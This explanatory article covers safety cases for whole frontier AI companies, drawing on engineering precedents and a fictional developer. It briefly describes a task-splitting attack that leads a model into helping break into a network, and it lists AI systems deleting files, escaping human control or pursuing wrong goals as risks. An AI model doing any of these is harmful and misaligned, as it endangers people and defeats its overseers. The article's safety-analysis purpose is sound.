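# Organizational Safety and Security Cases for Frontier AI Companies

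## What a safety case is, and the proposal to write one for a whole AI company

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system or activity is safe enough in a stated context. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, offshore oil platforms and military equipment, usually before a major decision such as whether to build, license or switch on the system. A security case is the same kind of argument about resistance to attack, theft and tampering. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have taken up the idea for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability yet reached.

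Most of that work concerns one AI system at a time. In a January 2026 paper on auditing AI companies, Miles Brundage and colleagues called for research toward an "organizational safety and security case", a single reasoned account of the risk from everything a company does. It would borrow its structure from ordinary safety cases, but no standard method for writing one exists.

### How a safety case works

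Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, defined a safety case as documented evidence that makes "a convincing and valid argument" that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. No machine is perfectly safe, so somebody has to state how much risk is tolerable, and a conclusion about a machine in one factory may not hold in another. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add that a system counts as unsafe by default until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe. They write that the developer usually writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or a regulator then decides.

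The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of engineers, maintains a standard for drawing such arguments as diagrams. The running example in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is a fictional automated press in a factory. Here is most of it in outline:

- **Top claim:** the press is acceptably safe to operate in this plant. *Context: the press design, the way staff operate it, the plant.*
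  - **Argument step:** go through every operating hazard that the engineers identified. *Context: the list of hazards.*
    - **Claim:** the design deals adequately with the risk that the plunger traps an operator's hands.
    - **Claim:** the design deals adequately with the risk that the drive machinery traps an operator's hands.
      - **Claim:** a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts.
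        - **Claim:** the press design provides adequate protection.
          - **Evidence:** an inspection report.
      - **Claim:** the press halts safely if someone tampers with the cage. *(Argument still to come.)*
    - **Claim:** the design deals adequately with the risk that the drive machinery traps an operator's upper body.
  - **Argument step:** show that the press complies with every standard and regulation that applies. *Context: the list of standards, with one claim of compliance for each.*

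The top claim is the statement that the rest of the case has to support. Sub-claims are narrower statements that together are supposed to establish the claim above them. Whether they do depends on the argument step, the reasoning that joins one level to the next. In the press example, the first step amounts to "if we have dealt with each hazard on the list, we have dealt with the hazards". Evidence is at the bottom level, as a reference to something a reader can examine.

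Context specifies what the words in a claim refer to, and it applies to everything below that claim. An assumption is a statement the author relies on without arguing for it. SCSC's standard example is that the engineers have identified all credible hazards. If that assumption is false, the press can still injure someone even if every claim in the first branch is true.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents claims ("goals") as rectangles, argument steps ("strategies") as parallelograms, and evidence ("solutions") as circles. Arrows with solid heads show support, and arrows with hollow heads point to context. Loops are not allowed, so a claim cannot support itself, even indirectly.

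The other common notation comes from Adelard, the London consultancy where Bishop and Bloomfield worked. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes the notation's three main elements, and the press argument fits them almost unchanged. The claims remain claims, the step "go through every identified hazard" becomes an argument node, and the inspection report becomes an evidence node. The writer may leave out an argument node where the reasoning is obvious. Definitions and scope go into the text of the claim.

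Under the GSN standard, a goal with two strategies beneath it needs both. Bishop and Bloomfield also allow two independent arguments for the same claim, so that the claim can survive a flaw in one of them. A reader of a safety case has to know which arrangement it uses, because a claim that needs both branches is no longer supported if either one fails.

Bishop and Bloomfield list three kinds of argument that a safety case can use: deterministic, such as a proof that software meets its specification; probabilistic, such as a failure rate from reliability testing; and qualitative, such as the staff's skills and experience. Qualitative arguments have only an indirect link to safety, and much of what anyone can currently offer about an AI company's management is qualitative.

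A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Suppose a mechanic replaced the press's safety cage a month after the inspection. The inspection report is still accurate about the old cage, but it doesn't support a claim about the press as it is now. SCSC asks reviewers to identify exactly which part of the case a challenge applies to, because challenging sound evidence leaves it unclear what else in the case must be rejected. Or suppose an accident at another plant reveals that such presses can throw metal fragments. The hazard list is then incomplete, which casts doubt on the whole first branch, although each claim in it may be true.

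SCSC distinguishes two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is a counter-claim with its own argument and evidence, while undercutting brings a new fact directly against part of the case. A challenge can fail, for instance if the mechanic's records include a fresh inspection of the new cage. If it succeeds, somebody has to judge how much of the case it affects, since there is no mechanical rule for deciding this. A finished case may also include some defeaters as doubts that the author has examined and accepted. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), summarizing a stricter method called Assurance 2.0, list defeaters as a standard ingredient along with claims, arguments and evidence. The method also allows claims to include probabilities, for example that a safety device fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

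The notation only documents what an author asserts, as SCSC makes clear, and does not make the argument true. UK MOD's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, guidance for British defense projects, also warns that a tidy diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigor, and that readers find omissions harder to spot than faults in what is on the page. The second warning is especially relevant to AI companies, because a safety case for a whole company could omit far more important things than one for a factory press.

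### One system, or the whole company

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a single AI model with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model could not cause harm on that scale even if it tried, which is one of several types of argument a developer could make. The evidence includes capability tests, a report from outside testers who tried to make the model misbehave, and a consultation with experts about which capabilities would be dangerous. The case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, plus some further training. Once the model improves beyond that, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues intend the sketch as an illustration and do not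 claim that such a case would be sound.

The sketch covers only one system in one setting. Companies also publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing severe AI risks. According to Buhl and colleagues, a framework is an organization-level policy for all of a developer's frontier systems, while a safety case covers an individual system. A developer can use a safety case to document that it followed its framework for a particular model. It then also has to justify the framework itself, for instance by arguing that its capability thresholds are in the right place and that a model below them is safe to release.

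A company could have a sensible framework and a respectable safety case for each of its models without anyone having argued that its activities taken together are acceptably safe. The framework covers the whole company but is a plan rather than an argument, and each safety case argues only about one system. Some of the most important facts about a company don't belong to any single product, such as where it stores model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), who can overrule a safety objection, and what unreleased models are doing on internal machines.

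Engineering practice allows a safety argument to cover more than a single system. SCSC's umbrella term is "assurance case", and its definition covers "a system, service or organisation". Bishop and Bloomfield describe layered cases, which translate a target for a whole plant, such as a maximum accident rate, into requirements for the computer system and then for its hardware and software. Each part has its own subsidiary case, whose top claim serves as evidence one level up. An organizational case would presumably work similarly, with system-level cases among its modules, which are self-contained parts that other parts rely on through stated assumptions. The analogy is limited, though, because a plant designer often knows how component failure rates combine into an accident rate, and there is no agreed equivalent for an AI company.

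Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also argue for a wider view, from within safety engineering. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they object that safety cases for AI concentrate on the moment of deployment, whereas in established industries the case grows with the system from early design to retirement. Their example is the aircraft engine, which engineers consider safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, with passing tests only one part of the argument. They also dispute earlier work on AI safety cases that they read as implying that arguments from organizational and training culture matter only for weak systems. They argue that a more capable and opaque system has more need of a safe organization around it.

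Two points from the same critics are reasons for caution about an organizational case. They object to splitting a case into separate pieces, such as a standalone "pretraining safety case", because the stages of development affect one another, and an organizational case would need many more pieces. They also note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains despite efforts to join them. A combined case for a company would have to join them from the start.

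### What Brundage and colleagues propose

Brundage and colleagues come to the idea through auditing. They mainly propose that independent auditors with deep access to confidential information should verify AI companies' safety and security claims and evaluate the companies' practices against relevant standards. They argue that assessing the company as a whole matters most, even when an audit examines only part of it.

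The organizational case takes up a few sentences at the end of that argument. They call for research toward a standardized framework that would combine different inputs into "a composite picture of a company's risk profile", and they give an organizational safety and security case as an example. They add that this research should draw on safety-critical engineering, including safety cases. They regard their own AI Assurance Levels, a four-point scale of how much confidence an audit justifies, as an early step.

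So they ask for research and supply no finished method. They propose no top claim, no template for dividing one up, and no rule for weighing, say, excellent test results on a model against a badly guarded server room. They do describe what an assessor must examine at a company and which harms to look for, and most of the content of an organizational case would come from that description.

They divide what to look at into three "lenses":

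- **Models and systems.** This means all of them: models in development, small cheap models, versions with different guardrails for a particular customer, the filters and instructions around each model, and safeguards such as user authentication.
- **Computing hardware.** Auditors need to know how much a company has, how secure it is, and how the company divides it between training and use. A large training run that nobody announced would show up here, if anywhere. Gaps in a company's own records of its computing could mean that it does not fully understand its own activities, or that it is trying to mislead the auditors.
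- **Governance.** This covers who decides on development and release, how the company responds to incidents, how clearly it assigns responsibility, and what its safety and security culture is like.

Poor governance is a source of risk, and it also reduces how far the rest of the safety case can be trusted. For example, an evaluation report is less trustworthy if its writer was under pressure to produce a pass. In safety case terms, a finding about governance can be a defeater for evidence in a different branch of the argument.

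The harms fall into four categories, which Brundage and colleagues compared with the published policies of seven large AI companies, two American state laws and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Risk category | Examples | Company policies | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud | Partly covered | Partly covered | Fully covered |
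| Unintended system behavior | An AI system deletes critical files, or escapes human control | Partly covered | Partly covered | Fully covered |
| Information security | Theft of model weights, sabotage of a model, leaks of customer data | Fully covered | Fully covered | Fully covered |
| Emergent social phenomena | Emotional dependence on AI, facilitation of self-harm | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered |

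If the top claim of a safety case were only that the company had followed its own policies, the case would have the same gaps as those policies. It would address misuse, unintended behavior and social harms only partially, however good the evidence.

To check the list, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The four categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car incidents, and those that did not cause very significant harm. This result is reassuring about past incidents but much less so about unprecedented catastrophes. The list deliberately excludes slow structural effects, such as people losing skills that they hand over to AI or a society growing more vulnerable to power cuts, because it is meant to contain harms directly linked to what a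 company does or fails to do.

### Four abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues base their argument for looking at the whole company on what they call abstraction errors, which are wrong conclusions about a company drawn from correct findings about one of its parts. They describe four types, each corresponding to a weak point in the structure of a safety case. The scenarios below are hypothetical and based on the kinds of examples they give.

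**Portfolio blindness** comes from examining only the most visible or best-behaved system. Suppose auditors spend three weeks on a company's public chatbot and find that its safeguards against cyberattacks work well. Meanwhile, the company has delivered a version with fewer guardrails to a customer-controlled data center, and its own engineers use an internal tool with much broader permissions. The finding about the chatbot is true but a poor guide to the company, because the riskier surfaces (the settings in which a model runs) were never on the auditors' list. This is the same problem as the press with an incomplete list of hazards. An organizational case therefore needs an explicit claim, with evidence, that its inventory of models and uses is complete.

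**Configuration drift** can make test results out of date even if the model hasn't changed. Say a company tests a system in March with good results. In April it lets the system run code, relaxes the threshold on a safety filter, and starts sending some users' requests to another model at busy times of day. The tested model's weights are the same, but the March results no longer describe what the public is using. The problem can exist from the first day if the auditors tested a staging version that differed from the released one. An author can guard against it by writing the configuration into the case as context and treating it as a validity condition, a stated fact that must stay true for the conclusion to hold and that someone must keep checking.

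**Safe components can form an unsafe system.** One of SCSC's illustrations is the natural "divide and conquer" step of arguing that a system is safe because subsystems A, B and C are safe. With AI that step often fails. Suppose a model reliably refuses when a user asks it to break into an office network. A program built around the model divides the job into small tasks, such as listing the machines on a network, explaining an error message and writing a script to try a login, and passes them to the model one by one. The model does each task because it looks like ordinary technical work.

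An auditor who looks only at the model can also overstate the danger, because a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls. Whether the auditor overstates or understates the danger, the assessment lacks a claim about the system as a whole, which no amount of evidence about its parts can replace.

**Strong product security beside weak internal security** is the fourth variety. A company's public service might have careful authentication, limits on how fast users can send requests, and staff who watch for abuse, while hundreds of employees can read the stored model weights. A thief who copied the weights would have the model without those protections, which would defeat every claim in the safety case that relies on them. Brundage and colleagues note elsewhere that someone could carry weights out of a data center on a USB stick. They report that at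 least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and they think there are likely other cases the public doesn't know about. Intellectual property includes more than weights, so these thefts are stronger evidence of weak internal security than of stolen models.

Brundage and colleagues insist that abstraction errors are not rare. They support this mostly by explaining how the errors arise and giving examples, and there have been too few audits of AI companies to count how often they went wrong. The reasoning is still persuasive, because each type of error involves an inference from a part to the whole that fails unless someone argues for it separately.

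An organizational case might not avoid these errors. If its inventory is incomplete, a company-wide argument has the same portfolio blindness on a larger scale, and readers may trust it more because it is supposed to cover everything. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that it is very hard to establish that a company has left nothing important out, which they call the completeness problem.

The amount of work required is another worry. Bishop and Bloomfield report that assessing the software for a computer-based protection system at Canada's Darlington nuclear plant took about 50 person-years, probably more than developing it. Unlike an AI company, that system had a narrow function and was not changing every few weeks.

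### How it differs from neighboring documents

An organizational case overlaps with several existing types of documents and activities, and could draw on all of them. A system card is a company's description of one model or system, usually published at release, and need not argue anything about the rest of the company. A safety framework sets out what the company intends to do about severe risks, whereas an organizational case would have to argue that what the company has done is enough. An audit is an examination by an independent party, who might test an organizational case but should not write it. A compliance checklist records which required practices the company followed, but does not establish whether following them makes anyone safe.

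The last distinction is the easiest to lose in practice. Feakins and colleagues use the established term "paper safety" for a case that has become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming a decision already made. They propose tying the case to finding and reducing hazards from the start of development, so that the company can still change what it builds if the argument has a gap.

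## Company-wide and site-wide safety cases in other industries

British companies have written safety cases for whole sites and whole operations for decades. Feakins and colleagues date the first formal safety case to the nuclear industry in 1965. Regulations on hazardous industrial sites first made safety cases a legal requirement in 1984, according to *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, a Human Factors 101 article by a former specialist at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The use of safety cases spread to the offshore industry after a disaster there.

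On 6 July 1988, gas escaped and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. Two neighboring platforms then kept pumping oil into a shared pipeline, which fed the fire. A safety case for the pump would have missed most of this, because the problems were in how shifts passed on information and who could stop production on the other platforms. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators submit a safety case for each installation, covering its management as well as its equipment. Regulations requiring this followed in 1992.

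### Railway companies

When the government privatized the railways, it required safety cases from the new companies. Under *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994*, a company in control of track or stations could not let trains use them until HSE had accepted its safety case. According to Johnson's *Safety Cases*, a company had to set out its safety policy and objectives, a risk assessment, its safety management systems and its measures for controlling risk. The safety case was therefore about a company running a railway, and the locomotives were only part of that.

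HSE's inspectors decided whether to accept the safety case of Railtrack, the company that owned the track. Railtrack decided whether to accept the train operators' cases, while the inspectors monitored the process. In October 1999 a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit another, killing 31 people. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. Cullen also led the inquiry into this crash. According to Thompsons Solicitors' *Cullen 2 Railtrack 0*, he concluded that a commercial company should not have been setting safety standards for other commercial companies and assessing their safety cases. By then, new regulations had given the job of assessing the operators' cases to HSE.

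Cullen's witnesses also criticized the documents themselves. Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) quotes a senior railway inspector who called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". Another witness complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Such an audit can confirm that a company does everything its safety case describes even when the case is wrong.

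In 2006 the government replaced railway safety cases with certificates, which a company gets by showing that it has an adequate safety management system. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) gives the reasons. The main one was European law, since a 2004 directive required a common system of certificates. The government also wanted less bureaucracy, and it wanted inspectors to spend less time reading safety cases and more time checking what operators did on the ground. The department considered the two systems "broadly comparable in intention and effect", but they differ in ways that matter to anyone designing a case for a fast-changing company:

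| | Safety case (2000 regulations) | Safety certificate (2006 regulations) |
|---|---|---|
| How long acceptance lasts | Indefinitely, with a review after three years | Up to five years |
| Can the regulator withdraw it? | No provision for this | Yes |
| When the company changes its arrangements | HSE must agree to material changes first | The company notifies the regulator |

The certificates have stricter rules on expiry than the safety cases did, but looser rules on change. The switch also ended train operators' obligation to comply with the safety case of the track owner, by then Network Rail, which worried about losing this. The directive instead treated all the companies as equals with a duty to cooperate. An AI company that rents computing from a cloud provider has a similar problem, because its organizational case relies on the security of a provider it doesn't control.

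Nobody has shown whether railways are safer under safety cases or under the new regulations. The Department for Transport put the cost of mainline accidents at £1.32 billion over ten years but could not estimate how much of that the change would save. In its *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety)* (2016), 71% of 56 survey respondents agreed that the new regulations were working well, but the survey measured opinion rather than safety. Rail safety had generally improved since 1994, so it improved under safety cases. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025), by the rail regulator ORR, calls the present record one of the best in the world. New trains, signals and working practices could account for both the earlier improvement and the present record.

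### Hazardous sites and nuclear sites

Operators of Britain's most dangerous chemical and fuel sites must send the authorities a safety report covering the whole site. The current rules date from 2015 and derive from a European directive adopted after a 1976 release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy. The operator must demonstrate that it has put into effect a policy for preventing major accidents and a management system for carrying out that policy. The authorities examine the report and tell the operator their conclusions, and they must stop a site from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient. They also identify groups of neighboring sites where an accident at one could cause an accident at another, and the operators of those sites must exchange information.

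The Buncefield oil depot north of London was subject to an earlier version of these rules. In December 2005 a gasoline tank there overflowed and the vapor exploded, injuring more than 40 people. Safety reports for such depots had treated a large pool of burning fuel as the worst case, so they did not cover an explosion like this one. The regulators' 2011 report found that the systems for filling tanks were deficient and that staff did not follow them properly, even though independent auditors had examined the systems. A claim that a management system works therefore needs evidence of how staff do the work, such as what operators do when a gauge sticks.

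The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes principles to guide its inspectors in judging safety cases. They include numerical targets, some for a single facility and some for a whole site. Each target has a level that a new facility should at least meet and a much lower level below which inspectors need not press for improvement. For the risk that accidents at a site will kill a particular person outside it, the two levels are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, they are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year.

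Such a target stops an operator from building ten facilities that are each just safe enough on their own. An AI company could likewise set one limit on the total risk from all its models and their uses. But no operator can check a frequency of 1 in 100,000 years against experience. That figure comes from a model of how equipment and people fail, and the model can be incomplete.

The Fukushima accident exposed an omission in nuclear risk analysis, which had mostly studied reactors one at a time. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to several reactors at the Japanese plant together, and three melted down. Hydrogen from the third reactor flowed through shared pipes into the fourth reactor's building and blew it up, even though the fourth reactor held no fuel. Explosions also wrecked cables and hoses that workers had laid to rescue other reactors. Later that year Britain's chief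 nuclear inspector recommended that safety cases for new sites with several reactors show that operators could deal with several serious events at once. In 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency published a technical approach to assessing the combined risk from several reactors, which has to include shared causes of failure that single-reactor assessments leave out. The method is still new, although the nuclear industry has kept failure data for half a century.

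### Aurora's case for a self-driving company

Aurora, an American company that develops self-driving trucks, published a safety case framework in 2021. It is the closest precedent to an organizational case at an AI company, since the product is software that learns from data and changes often. The top claim is that Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

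- **Proficient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe when everything works normally.
- **Fail-safe:** it is acceptably safe when parts fail.
- **Continuously improving:** the company evaluates and fixes safety problems that it finds.
- **Resilient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- **Trustworthy:** the company itself can be trusted, which takes in its safety culture, its openness and its use of outside reviewers.

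The third and fifth claims are about the organization and are at the same level as the claims about driving. If the company stopped investigating near misses, the top claim would lose its support even if the trucks drove perfectly. But the published framework consists mainly of claims, so an outsider can see what Aurora thinks it has to prove but not most of the evidence.

Aurora decided for itself when its safety case was complete, and no regulator had to accept the case before the company began driverless operation. In spring 2025 it announced that it had finished the case for a route between Dallas and Houston, and began running trucks there without drivers. Within weeks, the truck manufacturer PACCAR asked for a person in the driver's seat because of prototype parts in its vehicles. Aurora agreed, though it maintained that safe operation did not require one.

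### The Nimrod safety case

Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. He told an oil industry conference on the 25th anniversary of the Piper Alpha disaster that Nimrods had helped coordinate the rescue (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*).

On 2 September 2006, the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refueling in the air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. The executive summary of Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, traces the accident to three design changes: a duct for very hot air in about 1969, an addition to it in about 1979, and permanent equipment for air-to-air refueling in about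 1989. Fuel most likely overflowed during refueling and reached the hot duct in a bay the crew could not get to.

According to the UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. The duct was meant to be hot, and the valve that released the fuel also worked as designed. A safety case is supposed to catch this abstraction error, in which safe components form an unsafe system.

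The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Nimrod Review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence team completed the third, with the defense technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both categories, including H73, a fire at the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company implied that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ's representatives signed off without reading any of the company's reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully and later classified H73 as "Tolerable".

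Parts of the case were plainly false, as the MASSC manual sets out:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects this zone | The zone had neither |
| The hot duct is in use only while the engines start | It was in routine use throughout the flight |
| Insulation lowers the surface temperature of the ducts | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
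| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 |

A mechanic or a crew member could have corrected most of these errors in an afternoon. But the staff at the Nimrods' home base had no part in writing the case, and few knew of it. The only computer with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site. In November 2004, four months before the work ended, a hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod. In safety case terms, the rupture was a defeater, but nobody reopened the argument.

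Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who assumed this saw the safety case as a record of something they already knew. The ministry was also trying to cut its logistics branch's costs by 20% in five years, and its Nimrod team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case with too little supervision.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but writing them differently. He wanted them short, written in-house with a major role for front-line crews and mechanics, and renamed "Risk Cases", so that writers would argue that they had controlled the risks, not that the aircraft was safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry later reviewed and rejected risk cases. Haddon-Cave still calls the method "invaluable" when used properly, and he concluded that a careful Nimrod case would have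 prevented the accident. That conclusion supports safety cases in principle, but it also means that the one the ministry paid for provided no protection.

One disaster cannot show how common such failures are, but the MASSC manual lists problems that HSE found in real safety cases across the industries it regulates. Several match those in the Nimrod safety case: assertions in place of reasoning, major hazards that were never identified, and uncertainty about who owns the case. HSE also found that some cases dealt badly with software and human behavior, the two subjects that would make up most of an AI company's case.

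### Do safety cases work?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known criticism of safety cases in a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. An engineer trying to show that the Nimrod is safe looks for design documents, not for the leaks that someone trying to show it is dangerous would look for. Reviewers are also at risk, because a persuasive case presents the system from its author's point of view. She also objected that people were promoting safety cases with little evidence that they reduce accidents, since most of the literature was about how to write them.

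*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* raises a related worry about a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and have little time left to make it safe.

Some of the replies concern whether the bias is unique to safety cases. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve American civil aircraft designs did not suffer from it just as badly. They mostly check compliance with detailed rules, and they too examine evidence from a company that wants approval. A message in another thread on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), argues that some systems are safe in operation even though the argument for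 their safety has many flaws. A bad safety case therefore does not prove that a system is dangerous, and counting bad cases would not settle whether the method works.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at the University of York, reject some criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. They also point out that nobody has established whether most other safety activities are effective or worth their cost. That is a fair argument against singling out safety cases, but it doesn't give a company a reason to adopt one. Hobbs (2015) is more pessimistic, and in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of this bias.

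The empirical studies are small and mostly measure opinion. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and experts, who generally found safety cases useful for communicating about safety across disciplines but complained of poor tools and a shortage of experienced people. Nobody has compared accidents at similar organizations with and without safety cases, which is the study needed to answer Leveson. Such a comparison would be difficult because major accidents are rare, and a government that introduces safety cases usually changes other things in the same year.

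This evidence suggests that a safety case is a reasonable way to organize an argument, but that having one should not by itself inspire much confidence. The obvious way to counter bias is to make someone with full access and no stake in the result responsible for searching the case for defeaters. Haddon-Cave reports an observation by Tim Kelly, who developed much of Goal Structuring Notation, that challenging a safety case takes different skills from building one, and that the skills to challenge it are too often missing. QinetiQ held the challenger's role on the Nimrod, so appointing a challenger is not enough.

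### What carries over to an AI company

The first lesson an AI company could apply is to have the people who operate its systems help write the case. For example, if the organizational case states that a misuse filter checks every request to the company's strongest model, an on-call engineer may know that an internal tool bypasses the filter, just as any Nimrod crew knew that the hot duct ran throughout the flight. A compliance team or a consultant working from design documents would probably not know about the bypass.

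A company could also put its unresolved hazards on the first page of its safety case. If the ministry's managers had seen at the top of the Nimrod case that 40% of the hazards were still open, they would have found it harder to sign and had reason to distrust the record of 30 years without this accident. An AI company that has released models for several years without a catastrophe has an even weaker record to rely on, because its latest model did not exist for most of that time.

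Methods based on accident statistics transfer poorly to frontier AI. British rail analysts could calculate a ten-year average of 0.4 passenger deaths per billion passenger kilometers and put a price on the accidents. An AI company can count frequent harms such as fraud or deleted files if it keeps good records, but it has no comparable history for a stolen model or an engineered pandemic. Any figure it gives for these will therefore depend heavily on judgment.

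The older precedents also assume that facilities and equipment change slowly. A nuclear site has a fixed boundary and keeps the same reactors for decades, and a five-year railway certificate suits a company whose trains change slowly. An AI company may change its models and safeguards several times in a few months, and some of its models run in other companies' data centers. It also faces people who are trying to defeat its safeguards, which none of these safety cases was designed mainly to address. These people can adapt, unlike a physical hazard. A thief who learns which servers are well protected can target others, whereas a hot duct ignites fuel whether or not anyone has inspected it.

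Aurora's case is the most useful model for software that changes quickly, but Aurora could start with one highway between two cities and limit its safety argument to that route. Most AI companies cannot narrow the setting this way. A company whose models already write code, answer medical questions and run inside other firms' products would have to narrow the claim instead, for example to one kind of harm over a fixed period.

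## Choosing the top claim and dividing it into parts

The top claim of an organizational case has to specify the harms it covers, the company activities that could cause them, the time period, the baseline for comparison, and the upper limit on risk. "The company is safe" cannot be the top claim, because two people could agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether it is safe if one is thinking of engineered pandemics and the other of leaked customer data.

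Take a fictional developer called Calder, which has three models in use:

- **The flagship.** Anyone can use it through a website. Filters block help with weapons and hacking.
- **The research model.** This is more capable than the flagship, and Calder has not released it. About 300 employees use it to write code and run experiments, with most of the filters off.
- **The pharma variant.** A drug company runs this copy of the flagship in its own data center. Calder removed some of the biology filters because they blocked ordinary drug research.

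Calder is also training a successor to the flagship on rented servers, and it pays contractors to test its models. Two years ago it published the weights of a small model, which anyone can still download.

### Which harms, over what period

Safety frameworks typically cover a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider set, including fraud, deleted files and self-harm. A wider claim makes it harder to find one measure that fits every risk it covers.

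A severity cutoff solves that problem by excluding smaller events. Suppose Calder limits its claim to single events that kill at least 1,000 people. The claim then excludes self-harm that the flagship encourages, however many users are affected, because each case is a separate event. Calder would need a second top claim for these cases with its own measure, such as serious cases per million users.

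A cutoff also separates harms that have the same cause. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could do billions of dollars of damage, and who decides. A minor incident with the research model might fall far below Calder's cutoff and still be the best available evidence about a major one. Such an incident belongs in the case as evidence even if the top claim does not cover it.

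Calder's limit should cover its total risk per year, not the risk from each model, just as some nuclear limits apply to a whole site. The claim should count the harms Calder makes possible during the year, even if they happen later. For example, a thief who copies Calder's weights in 2027 might not use them until 2029.

### What counts as part of the company

Risk management standards ask an organization to identify its role, such as developer, provider or user of AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that frontier AI blurs these roles, and that no standard method exists for listing what a system depends on or who is responsible at each connection. A reasonable rule for Calder is to include everything it can still change and everything its past decisions still make possible.

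The research model is clearly inside the boundary, since it is Calder's most capable model and has the fewest filters. Real companies draw this line more narrowly. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's Risk Reports cover its "models and actions" as of a stated date. They include every public model, but they include an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. This rule keeps the report manageable, but the company has to assess a model before deciding whether to leave it out. An organizational case would need to explain each exclusion.

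Calder should also include the successor still in training. It has no users, but someone could steal a half-finished version, and researchers may already be testing it with access to tools.

The pharma variant is harder, because Calder cannot see what the drug company's staff ask the model or who can enter the server room. Calder still chose to send the weights there with fewer filters. Brundage and colleagues do not discuss audits of companies that only use other developers' models, so Calder's case may be the only place where anyone examines this variant.

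The boundary includes contractors and employees as people who might misuse or steal a model. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, a developer be able to argue that even insiders with the most access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. This argument would cover contractors, staff up to the chief executive, and internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product.

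Calder does not control its cloud provider, but it can state exactly what it relies on the provider to do, such as keeping other customers off the machines Calder uses. It can also attach any evidence the provider will share. If the provider shares none, Calder should mark the assumption as unsupported in the case.

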